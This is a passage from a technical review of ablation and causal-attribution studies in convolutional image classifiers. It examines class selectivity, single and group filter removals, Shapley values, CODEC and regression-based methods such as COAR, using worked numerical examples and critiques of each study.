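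The two groups also used different measures, one loss and the other accuracy, and one can improve while the other worsens. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on one image and 0.01 on another, and a removal changes these to 0.49 and 0.10. Accuracy falls from 50% to zero, but the mean loss improves from 2.64 to 1.51. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar effect in a newer image classifier. Holding parts of two blocks fixed lowered accuracy but raised the average log-probability of the correct class in 16 of 18 configurations.

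### A scene classifier measured class by class

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used accuracy on a single class as its main outcome. The network was a VGG-16 trained on Places, with an overall accuracy of 53.3%. The researchers removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, by setting the unit's output to zero, without retraining.

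For each class, they measured balanced accuracy at telling that class from all the others. Accuracy on images of the class counts for half the score and accuracy on all other images for the other half, so a network that never answers "ski resort" scores 50% on ski resorts. The intact network scored 81.4%. Losses on this scale are not comparable with those Zhou and colleagues report. If the share of ski resorts the network recognises falls by 30 percentage points and it makes no new mistakes on other scenes, its balanced accuracy falls by only 15 points.

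The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on the ski resort class respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues used single removals mainly to rank units for each class, and the losses they report come from removing several top-ranked units together. They ranked the units on training images and measured those losses on separate validation images, so units that ranked highly by luck could not inflate the result.

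Each unit was labelled by comparing its most active regions with the regions where another network had found a given object, material or colour. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. Units that were among the four most important for many scene classes matched these concepts more closely than units that mattered to one class or none.

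This helps to explain why class selectivity is an awkward measure of what a unit does. Snow can help a network recognise several kinds of scene, so a unit can respond specifically to snow without being specific to one class. Morcos and colleagues had noted that their results might not extend to such units, because they measured selectivity for classes and not for features. Bau and colleagues' findings suggest that the results don't extend to them, at least in the last convolutional layer of this network.

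Other studies from the period fit the same pattern. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes and some not at all. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) measured how independent each unit's responses were from those of other units in its layer. It found that interpretable units were more independent, but not critical to the network's ability to generalize.

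### Training networks to be less selective

Removal shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean class selectivity),

where cross-entropy is the usual measure of error and the mean covers all the convolutional layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

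For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α set to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve accuracy, but it could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by 2 percentage points. In a network similar to VGG16, a tenfold reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks.

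Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. Their experiment supports this as a claim about what networks can learn, but it doesn't show that selective units are unimportant in a network that has them. A network might recognise beds through one unit that responds strongly or through 20 units that each respond a little. Penalising selectivity may lead a network to use the 20 weaker units, but removing the bed unit from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet still lowers its accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points.

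The penalised networks might also have kept their selectivity in combinations of channels, where the penalty could not detect it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest class selectivity. Overall, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, which is evidence against that possibility, but in the last two convolutional layers it was very similar at every penalty strength. Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer, as did Zhou and colleagues in most of their examples. The evidence that selectivity disappeared is therefore weakest for the layers where the class effects are best documented.

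Leavitt and Morcos also argue that redundancy makes single removals misleading, as it can in the LeNet graphs. They cite Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed the weak link between selectivity and damage for single removals but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. Because of redundancy, a unit's feature may be important even if removing the unit has no effect, but redundancy doesn't cast doubt on a large measured effect, such as the 50-point loss on waterfalls.

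Researchers still disagree about how often a class depends heavily on one unit. More than half of the units in AlexNet's conv5 had a sizeable effect on at least one class, but AlexNet dates from 2012, and the results with batch normalization and dropout suggest that the figure would differ with other training methods.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years seems to have removed single channels from a newer convolutional classifier and measured accuracy on each class. The closest experiment is still the one by Ahmad and colleagues, who tested individual units of ConvNeXt-tiny for each class but cut only selected connections and didn't report how much each unit contributed to accuracy.

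Recent work mostly removes or restores groups of units. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sorted the neurons of LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into bands by weight size, removed one band at a time and retrained the network. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets fell to chance without the top 10% and did not recover in 20 rounds of training. They could make up for the loss of any other band. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that large weights predict damage, but the experiment removed whole groups and measured overall accuracy.

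Two results from models other than image classifiers also bear on selectivity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that switching off class-specific neurons in an audio model affected their own classes more clearly than switching off random neurons did. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found that restoring only the 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, did not improve image reconstruction. The old disagreement thus continues in new settings, but its original form, about single units and single classes, has still not been tested on a modern network.

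### Filters that matter for one prediction

A filter's effect can also vary a good deal between images of the same class. Debbi's *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) introduced CexCNN, which measures how much each filter matters to a network's decision about an image. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), CexCNN gives each filter a degree of responsibility for a class, then projects these values back onto the image to show which regions contributed most.

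Responsibility comes from the causal theory of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) defines it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the cause makes a difference. Suppose either of two filters is enough to keep the prediction "dog". Removing one has no effect unless the other is also removed, so k = 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. In its general form, responsibility assigns a nonzero value to redundant filters that a single removal would miss. But it measures only necessity, and *SUNY* (2023) criticises CexCNN for leaving out whether a filter is sufficient for a prediction.

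Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, uses a simpler definition. If P is the probability of the predicted class and P′ its probability after removing one filter, the filter's counterfactual information is

CI = P − P′.

A filter is "causal" for the prediction if its CI is above zero with all other filters left intact. CI is the total effect on one image with its sign reversed, measured on a probability instead of a logit. Debbi computed CI for every filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

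A filter that is causal for half of a class's images may have an ATE of zero, because opposite effects can cancel, as in the LeNet heatmaps. The ATE is also close to zero when a filter affects only a few images. For example, if removing a filter that responds to leashes lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.2 on two of 100 photographs and has no effect on the rest, its ATE is −0.004. The definition also sets no minimum effect size, so a filter with a CI of 0.000001 counts as causal.

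Measuring a filter's effect in probabilities instead of logits can reverse its sign. Suppose the logits are 5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and removing a filter lowers them to 4 and 2. The filter increases the dog logit, but removing it raises the probability of "dog" from 0.73 to 0.88, so the filter is not causal by this definition.

In Debbi's results, images of the same class tend to share a broad pattern of filter effects. His prototype for each class was the image that the network classified most confidently, and he correlated the CI values of other images with those of the prototypes. For 4,211 (70%) of 6,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, the prototype of the photograph's own class was among the five with the highest correlations, out of 1,000.

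The most important filters were less consistent. Debbi reports that only 1,400 photographs (23%) had all of their top three filters among the prototype's top ten. His formula would require just one shared filter, but the counts fit the stricter wording better. When the test compared each image's top ten filters with the prototype's top 30, 23% of photographs again passed, whereas random sets of those sizes drawn from 512 filters would share at least one filter about 46% of the time.

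CausAdv is designed to detect adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. For one attack, the basic iterative method, every filter had a CI of zero on ImageNet. Debbi interprets this as a complete absence of causal features, but it could also be a rounding effect. If the attack gives the wrong class a lead of 30 logits and removing a filter reduces the lead to 27, the wrong class's probability is so close to 1 in both cases that ordinary 32-bit numbers store it as exactly 1. The CI is then zero even though removing the filter changed the logits. Recording the logits as well would show which explanation is right.

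## Removing groups of channels chosen for one class

As the LeNet examples showed, removing filters one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. If either filter A or filter B is enough for the network to predict "dog", the network still predicts "dog" when one of them is removed, but not when both are.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members, gives each filter a share of the joint effect. One starts with all the filters removed, restores them one at a time, credits each filter with the change in score when it returns, and averages the credit over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B returns first raises the score to 1 and gets all the credit, because the other then adds nothing. Each returns first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2.

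In a network that needs both filters, the credit goes to whichever returns second, so the values are again 1/2 each.

| Network | Effect of removing one filter | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter is enough | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Both filters are needed | −1 | −1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value thus divides credit fairly, but it does not predict the effect of a removal. Responsibility, the measure CexCNN uses, does distinguish the two networks. It is 1/2 in the first and 1 in the second.

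Computing an exact Shapley value requires the score for every combination of filters, and 30 filters have about a billion combinations. In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced Neuron Shapley, which estimates the values by sampling. They found that removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet. More recent studies choose a group of channels for one class using a measure that requires less computation, then remove the whole group.

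### Eight filters for each class

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a database of facts about a network's components that people can search in plain English, for instance by asking which filters respond to dogs. To check that the filters a search returns matter, they intervened on those filters in a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 224 filters in three convolutional layers (32, 64 and 128) and a test accuracy of 84.66%.

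They assigned each filter to the class it is most selective for and took the eight most selective filters for each class. Their formula for selectivity is

s = 1 − H(p) / log 10,

where p is the filter's mean activity on each of the ten classes, scaled to add up to 1, and H is the entropy, which is highest when p is spread evenly. But this formula gives a filter the same score for every class. A filter equally active on dogs and cats and silent otherwise would score 0.70 for dogs, for cats and also for trucks. Chouman and colleagues report scores of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats for filter 81 in the last layer, so their code presumably uses a different formula.

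For each class, they took images that the network classified correctly, set the eight filters to zero and ran the images again. Accuracy fell by 38.3 percentage points on average, from 100% to 61.7%, while removing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. This control, which the masking experiment of Ahmad and colleagues lacked, shows that removing eight arbitrary filters does little damage. However, the chosen filters are necessary for only some images, since the network classifies more than six in ten correctly without them.

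The paper's text gives the sample as 100 correctly classified test images per class, but a table caption gives 1,000 per class. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, and the network classifies about 84.7% of them correctly, so the 1,000 is probably the total for all ten classes. With 100 images, an accuracy of about 62% on one class has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

The random sets have as many filters as the chosen ones, but Chouman and colleagues don't mention matching them by layer. Of the three filters they list for dogs (81, 39 and 122), at least two must be in the last layer, because the other layers have no filters numbered that high. If the random filters came from all three layers, part of the difference between removing chosen and random filters could be due to their layers. Removing the eight filters chosen for another class would be a stricter control,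 since those would be similar in layer and selectivity.

### More filters, and the case of deer

The gap between chosen and random filters was 11.2 points with three filters, 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight. Chouman and colleagues conclude that the network relies on populations of filters rather than single ones, and that their rule ranks the filters by strength. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the first three filters add an average of 3.7 points each to the gap, the next two 7.1 and the last three 3.1. If the strongest filters came first and their effects on accuracy added up, these averages would fall steadily.

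Redundancy could explain the rise in the middle, but so could the way accuracy is measured, since it changes only when another class overtakes the correct one. Suppose "dog" leads by 4 logits and each of eight filters adds 1 to that lead. Removing three filters leaves a lead of 1 and the same prediction, while removing five puts "dog" behind by 1, even though all the filters are equally strong and none is redundant. Recording the logits would show whether the filters' effects are additive.

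The gap between removing a class's own filters and removing random ones averaged about 38 points for nine classes, but was only 4.7 for deer. If removing random filters lowers accuracy on deer by the average 3.6 points, removing the deer filters lowers it by about 8, with a standard error of nearly 3. The deer filters may therefore matter no more for deer than random ones. The researchers also used only three random seeds, so a set no different from the three random ones would still do the most damage of the four a quarter of the time.

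Chouman and colleagues attribute the small gap to deer having only 24 selective filters, compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes. But a smaller pool should make the gap larger, because removing eight filters takes out a third of deer's pool and at most 28% of any other class's. A better explanation may be that filters not especially selective for deer also support the class. Or the network may default to "deer" when there is little evidence for any other class, in which case removing filters would rarely change that prediction. Counting how often the damaged network classifies other animals as deer could test this second explanation.

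### What amplification shows

For the opposite test, Chouman and colleagues took an image of one class and multiplied the outputs of eight filters chosen for another class, the target, by 30, 50 or 70. They counted a trial as a success if the prediction switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. Across 270 trials, covering 90 ordered pairs of classes at three strengths, the chosen filters succeeded in 76.3% and random filters in 6.7%. The chosen filters had similar success rates at each strength (73.3%, 75.6% and 80.0%), so the trials provide about as much evidence as a number of independent trials closer to 90 than 270.

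The success rate for random filters is low partly because only a change to one particular class counts as a success. If amplifying random filters always changed the prediction to a random wrong class, it would succeed 11% of the time, so a rate of 6.7% could come from a badly disrupted network. Chouman and colleagues take the gap between chosen and random filters as evidence that amplification does not simply overwhelm this network, but they would need to report how often random amplification changed the prediction at all to establish that.

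Ranking filters by selectivity for the target class, without requiring it to be each filter's top class, gave a success rate of 58.9%, which is 17.4 points lower than with that requirement. Both methods amplify eight filters by the same amounts, so the difference must come from the choice of filters. For example, filter 81 responds somewhat to cats, but amplifying it to produce "cat" strengthens "dog" more.

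The amplification test shows which class the chosen filters push towards, but not how much they contribute on an ordinary image or whether they are sufficient in normal operation. Suppose the target class trails the leading class by 8 logits, and a group of filters adds 0.2 to the target and nothing to the leading class. Multiplying the group's output by 50 raises its contribution to 10, which flips the prediction, even though removing the group would lower the target's logit by only 0.2. Almost any group that favours the target over its rivals will flip the prediction if it is amplified enough.

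The amplified values are also far outside the normal range. One first-layer filter has an average output of 0.128 and a maximum of 0.31 over the test images. Multiplying its average by 30 gives 3.8, about 12 times that maximum. A fairer test would set the chosen filters to the values they have on a real image of the target class. One could also remove all the other filters and see whether the network still recognises the class.

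Deer were among the easiest targets for amplification, although removing their filters did little damage. Both results make sense if other filters can also produce the prediction, as in the first network in the table above.

Results for other groups of classes are harder to interpret because the figures conflict. Changing the prediction from a vehicle to an animal succeeded 78% of the time and the reverse 36%, with about 50% for changes within each category. Weighted by the number of pairs, these average 54%, yet the paper reports an overall success rate of 72% over a wider range of strengths. It also reports that 25 of the 90 pairs failed at every initial strength, so success at any one strength could not exceed 72%, but it gives 80% for a factor of 70. After trying stronger amplification and other images, the researchers flipped 88 of the 90 pairs, but they rightly keep 76.3% as their main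 result.

### Estimating contributions instead of removing channels

ResNet-50 has 15,104 output channels in its 16 residual blocks, so removing each one separately takes 15,104 runs per image. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead use gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes, and remove only the channels they select from those estimates. They call the method CODEC. Calculating the contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 4.1 hours on one graphics card.

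The simplest estimate of the effect of removing a unit multiplies the unit's value by the gradient of the logit with respect to that value. In the small network with m = ReLU(3a − 2), y = m + a and a = 2, the gradient is 4, so the estimate is 8, but removing a lowers the logit by 6. The estimate is too high because the gradient falls from 4 to 1 once a drops below 2/3.

Integrated gradients, the main method in CODEC, corrects this by adding up gradients while the image gradually changes from a baseline to its final form. The contribution of hidden unit j is

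C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dt) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image, h_j is the unit's value along the way and y is the highest logit. In the small network, if a rises steadily from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first 2/3 of a unit and 4 for the remaining 4/3, which gives exactly 6. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral in ten steps, which would give 6.2 here. They then add up the contributions from all positions in a channel. A layer's contributions add up to the difference between the logit for the image and the logit for the baseline.

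That property does not make each channel's contribution equal to the effect of removing it. Let y = min(1, h₁ + h₂), with both units equal to 1 on the full image. If they rise together from 0, y stops growing when each reaches 0.5, so each contributes 0.5, but removing either alone has no effect. With y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), each again contributes 0.5, but removing either lowers y by 1. These contributions equal the Shapley values in the table, so they predict the effects of single removals no better. They can also depend on the path. If h₁ reached 1 before h₂ began to rise, h₁ would contribute 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

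A contribution reflects how small changes in a unit affect the logit along a path of partly faded images. Melander and colleagues call it a direct causal measure, but it only estimates the effect of removing a channel. Their ablations test that estimate.

### Contributions at different depths

Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every depth of ResNet-50, and in fewer still in later layers. They measured concentration with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. Many channels can therefore be active on an image without contributing much to its top logit.

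A channel can also raise the logit at some positions and lower it at others. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This correlation weakened with depth, so later channels were more likely to mainly raise or mainly lower the predicted class's logit. For example, an early channel that contributes +5 from some positions and −4.8 from others has a net contribution of only 0.2, so removing the whole channel could have a small effect even though its effects at individual positions are large.

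Contributions also became more varied with depth. Melander and colleagues averaged them by class and counted how many independent patterns (principal components) were needed to account for 95% of the variation between classes. The number grew through the network and was higher for contributions than for activations. This makes finding separate groups of channels for separate classes more plausible in later layers.

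### Finding groups of channels and testing them

To find these groups, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time. Its input is the list of a layer's positive channel contributions for one image. The autoencoder learns patterns called modes, usually three times as many as there are channels, each with a non-negative weight for every channel. It rebuilds the contributions c as

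ĉ = Dz,

where the columns of D are the modes and z contains their strengths on that image. The standard setting replaces strengths below 0.9 with zero, and none can exceed 1, so a mode is almost simply on or off. The rebuilt contributions accounted for 85% of the variance on average.

The autoencoder does not use class labels. For each class, the researchers found the mode whose strength correlated most closely with whether an image belonged to that class. They ranked the channels by their weight in that mode, then removed the top few per cent in an ablation test and kept only those channels in a preservation test. They compared accuracy on the chosen class with accuracy on another class picked at random.

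Removing 2% of the channels, taken from the two modes most closely correlated with the "black widow" spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, modes based on contributions required fewer removals than modes based on activations. Melander and colleagues also combined the modes correlated with dogs in general. Removing their channels from the later blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little loss of accuracy on other classes.

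Comparing the target with a second class partly replaces a control that removes random channels. Removing random channels should, on average, harm two randomly chosen classes about equally, so a consistent gap between the classes is evidence that the removed channels are specific to one of them. But with 1,000 ImageNet classes, a random class will rarely resemble the target, and Melander and colleagues' own visualisations suggest that similar classes would be harmed more. Two modes correlated with "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands in images of several classes. Testing the black widow channels on other spiders would be a stricter test of their specificity.

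The preservation test is weaker evidence. With only the selected channels left, the network classified the target class accurately but almost no other class. A network that labelled every image "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and zero on every other class. Showing that the preserved channels are sufficient for recognising the spider also requires counting how often the network labels other images "black widow". The balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues used would account for these errors.

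Ablations became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently there. If they number the blocks from 0, as in one of their plots, block 7 is also where ResNet-50 doubles its output from 512 to 1,024 channels and shrinks the feature maps. Ablating the same percentage then removes twice as many channels, so some of the increase could come from the network's design.

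The contributions also cover only the top logit. They don't measure how much a channel lowers the logit of a competing class, although removing a channel that does this could change the prediction. Melander and colleagues also computed contributions to the difference between the top two predictions and found them similarly concentrated in a few channels, but they do not describe ablations based on those contributions.

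The comparison with activations is the best evidence for the method, because both rankings go through the same steps. The contrast was even more striking in a vision transformer, where Melander and colleagues found that removing the most prominent units of activation modes from the deeper half of the network reduced performance on the unrelated class more than on the target. Strong activity on a class was therefore a poor guide to whether units supported it.

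### Removing channels in three orders

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, chose channels by the part of the image they are linked to. The method sends a channel's activity backwards through the network to the pixels, with small learned corrections along the way, to produce a picture for each channel. For one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu ranked each channel by the share of its picture's energy (the sum of squared pixel values) that fell on the tail.

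Shu then applied this ranking to all the Birman test images, removing channels from most to least tail-focused, in the reverse order, and in 50 random orders. With 70% of the channels gone, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the most tail-focused channels went first, 0.88 when the least tail-focused went first, and 0.83 for the random orders. A ranking from a single image therefore carried over to other images of the class. Fifty random orders are also a much better control than three. If none of them brings the probability as low as 0.61, chance alone would produce such a result about once in 51 times.

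The experiment doesn't show that the tail itself matters. Channels focused on the tail may be more active, or focused on the cat rather than the background. Repeating the ranking with equally large patches of the face and the background would help separate these explanations. The test also covers only one class and one reference photograph.

A simpler ranking would make a useful comparison. If the channels are in the last convolutional stage of a ResNet, removing one changes the logit by exactly minus its average value times its weight to the logit, as for the fc2 units of LeNet, so the channels can be ranked without a backward picture. The effect of removing several channels is exactly the sum of their individual effects. The probability could still stay high after many removals because the "Birman" logit started far above the others, rather than because the remaining channels compensated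 for the missing ones.

In a separate experiment on ConvNeXt-Base, a larger relative of ConvNeXt-tiny, Shu kept only some of the last layer's channels and trained a new linear classifier on them. One selection rule favoured channels whose responses vary widely and do not duplicate one another. With this rule, removing 90% of the channels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, from 88.23% to 87.50%. With 98% removed, which leaves about 21 of 1,024 channels, accuracy was 82.20% with the same rule, 80.72% with random selection and 80.17% with selection by activity.

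At that size, choosing the most active channels worked slightly worse than choosing at random, probably because many of them carry the same information. Because a new classifier can learn to use whatever information is left, these figures show how much the channels duplicate one another, not how many the original classifier could lose without retraining.

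## Predicting the effect of a removal with a fitted model

Removing the filters of a large network one at a time takes many runs, and even the full results would not show the effect of removing several filters together. Researchers can instead fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour and use it to predict the effects of removals. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, fitted a small regression for every channel and linked the regressions into a copy of the whole network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted one equation per image that predicts the network's output directly from the list of removed filters.

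### A regression for every channel

Narendra and colleagues built a structural causal model in which each channel depends on all the channels of the previous layer.

1. Run the images through the trained network and replace each channel's map with a single number. In the main version this is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values in the map.
2. Set a random 10% of the channels in a layer to zero, let the later layers respond, and add the resulting norms to the data.
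3. For each channel, fit a linear regression that predicts its norm from the norms in the previous layer.
4. Chain the regressions, feeding each layer's predicted norms into the next, until they give a value for each class.

Removing a channel means setting its norm to zero in the chain and recomputing the later layers. This matches a real ablation, because a map has a norm of zero only if all its values are zero. Setting the norm to 4, for example, would be ambiguous, because many different maps have that norm.

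The random zeroing in step 2 helps separate channels that normally rise and fall together. Suppose channels A and B have the same norm on every image, but the next layer uses only A. A regression on ordinary images could fit equally well with all the weight on B, and the copy would then show no effect of removing A. Including runs where A is zeroed but B is not rules this out.

The norm also discards the positions of the values in the map. Suppose two channels each have a single nonzero value, 4, and the next filter adds the two maps. The sum has a norm of 8 if the two values are at the same position and about 5.7 if they are not. Both input norms are 4 in either case, so no regression on norms can predict both output norms correctly.

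### A copy that beats the original

Narendra and colleagues tested the chain by classifying CIFAR-10 images with it. The last two columns show the squared error of the linear regressions, first as an average over channels and then for the worst channel.

| Network | Network accuracy | Causal model accuracy | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.36 | 12.9 |
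| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 3.44 | 307.3 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 22.2 | 375.9 |

They call these accuracies reasonable and satisfactory, but the LeNet5 result suggests that the copy may not be faithful. A faithful copy would repeat the network's mistakes, so its accuracy would match the network's 0.706. If both accuracies come from the same images, the copy and the network must disagree on at least 12.4% of them.

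It is also odd that regressions fitted to LeNet5's own activations classify images better than LeNet5 does. The two accuracies may have been measured on different images, such as test images for the network and training images for the copy. Or the last regression may have used the true labels, which would make the copy partly a new classifier. The paper refers only to "the dataset D", so it is unclear whether either explanation is right.

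The close match in accuracy for VGG19 is only limited evidence that the copy gives the same answers as the network. The network is wrong on 9.0% of images and the copy on 9.8%, so they could disagree on as few as 0.8% of images, if the copy repeats all of the network's errors, or as many as 18.8%, if they fail on different images. Counting how often they give the same answer would be a better test than comparing accuracies.

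For ResNet32, the copy loses almost 20 points, probably because the causal graph, as Narendra and colleagues describe it, connects each layer only to the one before. It leaves out the skip connections, so many of the regressions would lack some of the inputs they need.

### Why one bit per channel was not enough

In another version, Narendra and colleagues replaced each channel with one bit, which is 1 if the channel's norm is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the channel's mean norm plus a measure of its spread. For VGG19, random forests, the best type of regression, predicted 98.7% of the bits correctly on average. Yet the full chain classified images less accurately than random guessing. Narendra and colleagues suggest that reducing a map to one bit loses too much information.

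The 98.7% accuracy is also less impressive when compared with a constant guess. If the norms are normally distributed and the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, always predicting 1 would be right 84% of the time. VGG19 has 5,504 convolutional channels, so an error rate of 1.3% means about 70 wrong bits per image, even when every regression receives correct inputs. In the chain, each layer also receives errors from earlier layers.

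Lost information should push accuracy down to chance, though, not below it. The drop below chance might come from how the bits are coded. If the last layer gives probabilities, each class has a mean of about 0.1, and the predicted class usually has a value near 1. That is above the threshold, so the predicted class gets a 0 and the other nine get a 1. A program that picked the class with the highest value would then almost always be wrong. Narendra and colleagues don't describe how they turned the ten bits into a prediction, so this is only a guess.

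### An unchecked ranking

Narendra and colleagues used the version with norms to rank the filters of VGG19 by how far the copy's accuracy fell when they set each filter's norm to zero. They list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine layers. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked highest and filters 8, 55 and 10 lowest.

They did not check this ranking by removing the same filters from VGG19. They removed filters from all three real networks in order of variance, but this tests variance as a guide to importance, not the causal model. Checking the 54 listed filters would take only 54 runs through the test images. The check would be worth doing because single removals often barely change overall accuracy, as in the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied. A fitted model that already differs from the network on 0.8% or more of the images could easily rank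 such small effects in the wrong order.

Narendra and colleagues present the causal model as a less computationally demanding alternative to removing a filter, retraining the network and testing it again. But most of the studies so far remove filters from the trained network without retraining, and compared with that, the causal model saves only the computation needed to run the network. Retraining also measures a different effect, how well a network could do without that filter. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label sequences, found that the effects of ablation and retraining differed roughly tenfold under some normalization schemes.

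### Concepts in place of channels

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built a causal model from variables they hoped people would understand. They trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of a convolutional network, such as a VGG16 trained on photographs of pedestrians. Each autoencoder compressed a layer's channels into a few coded maps and reconstructed the channels from them. Training mainly penalised changes in the network's final class probabilities when the reconstruction replaced the original channels. It also favoured sparse, smooth maps, which are easier to interpret.

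Harradon and colleagues intervened on the coded maps because changing a channel directly might create a combination of values that no image could produce. They expected the autoencoder to preserve the normal relations between channels. It may do so for small changes, but an unusual code can still lead to an unusual reconstruction. The effects also describe the network with the autoencoders inserted, which may respond differently from the original.

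The expected causal effect compares setting a concept to some value with not intervening, then averages over the concept's possible values, weighted by their probability. Suppose half of all images contain a head. The network predicts a pedestrian with probability 0.9 when the head concept is set to "present", 0.1 when it is set to "absent", and 0.5 overall. The two effects are +0.4 and −0.4, so the average over all images is zero, even though the concept strongly affects the output. Given that the network predicted a pedestrian, the head was present with probability 0.9, and the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The measure therefore depends on what one knows about the image and the network's output.

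### Regression on random removals

Shah and colleagues don't model what happens inside the network. For one image z, they remove a random set of filters C_i by setting the filters' weights to zero, and record the output f(z, C_i). After many such runs, they choose the weights w_j and the constant b that minimise

Σ_i ( b + Σ_j w_j m_ij − f(z, C_i) )²,

where m_ij is 1 if filter j remains in run i and 0 if it is missing. The predicted effect of removing a set of filters is minus the sum of their weights. They call the method COAR, for component attribution via regression.

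The output is usually the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network is right. Shah and colleagues used a single logit for only one model, a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays, and that logit was for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

They tested the fitted equations by removing new random sets of filters from the real network and, for each image, correlating the measured margins with the predicted ones. The table gives the average correlation when the new sets are as large as those used for fitting. The vision transformer's components are rows of its weight matrices.

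| Network | Dataset | Components | Removed per run | Runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | plotted only |

According to the appendix, the ResNet-18 has 2,344 components. For the chest X-ray network, the correlation was 0.7 when 5% of the filters were removed and 0.6 when 10% were removed.

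In these experiments, the regression took 4.4 runs per filter for the ResNet-50 and almost 22 for the ResNet-18, while removing each filter separately takes one. But the regression predicted joint removals better. When Shah and colleagues instead added up the effects of single removals, the correlation for the ResNet-50 was 0.34. Squaring the correlations shows that the regression accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margin and the sum of single effects for about 12%.

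The regression still predicted better than single removals when it was fitted to a fifth of the data. For the ResNet-50, that is 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than it would take to remove each filter once. With fewer runs than unknowns, ordinary least squares would have no unique solution. The fitting software, fast-l1, may have dealt with this by penalising large weights, although the paper's formula doesn't include a penalty.

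They also tested neuron conductance, which uses essentially the same integral as the CODEC method of Melander and colleagues. Its correlation with the measured margins was low in all three networks, which suggests that contributions computed this way are a poor guide to how large an effect a random removal will have. This doesn't contradict the ablations of Melander and colleagues, who used contributions to choose groups of channels for a class.

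### What the weights measure

A model that adds up fixed weights cannot capture cases where one filter's effect depends on whether another is present. The two small networks from the discussion of Shapley values are examples. In one, either filter is enough for a score of 1, and in the other, both are needed.

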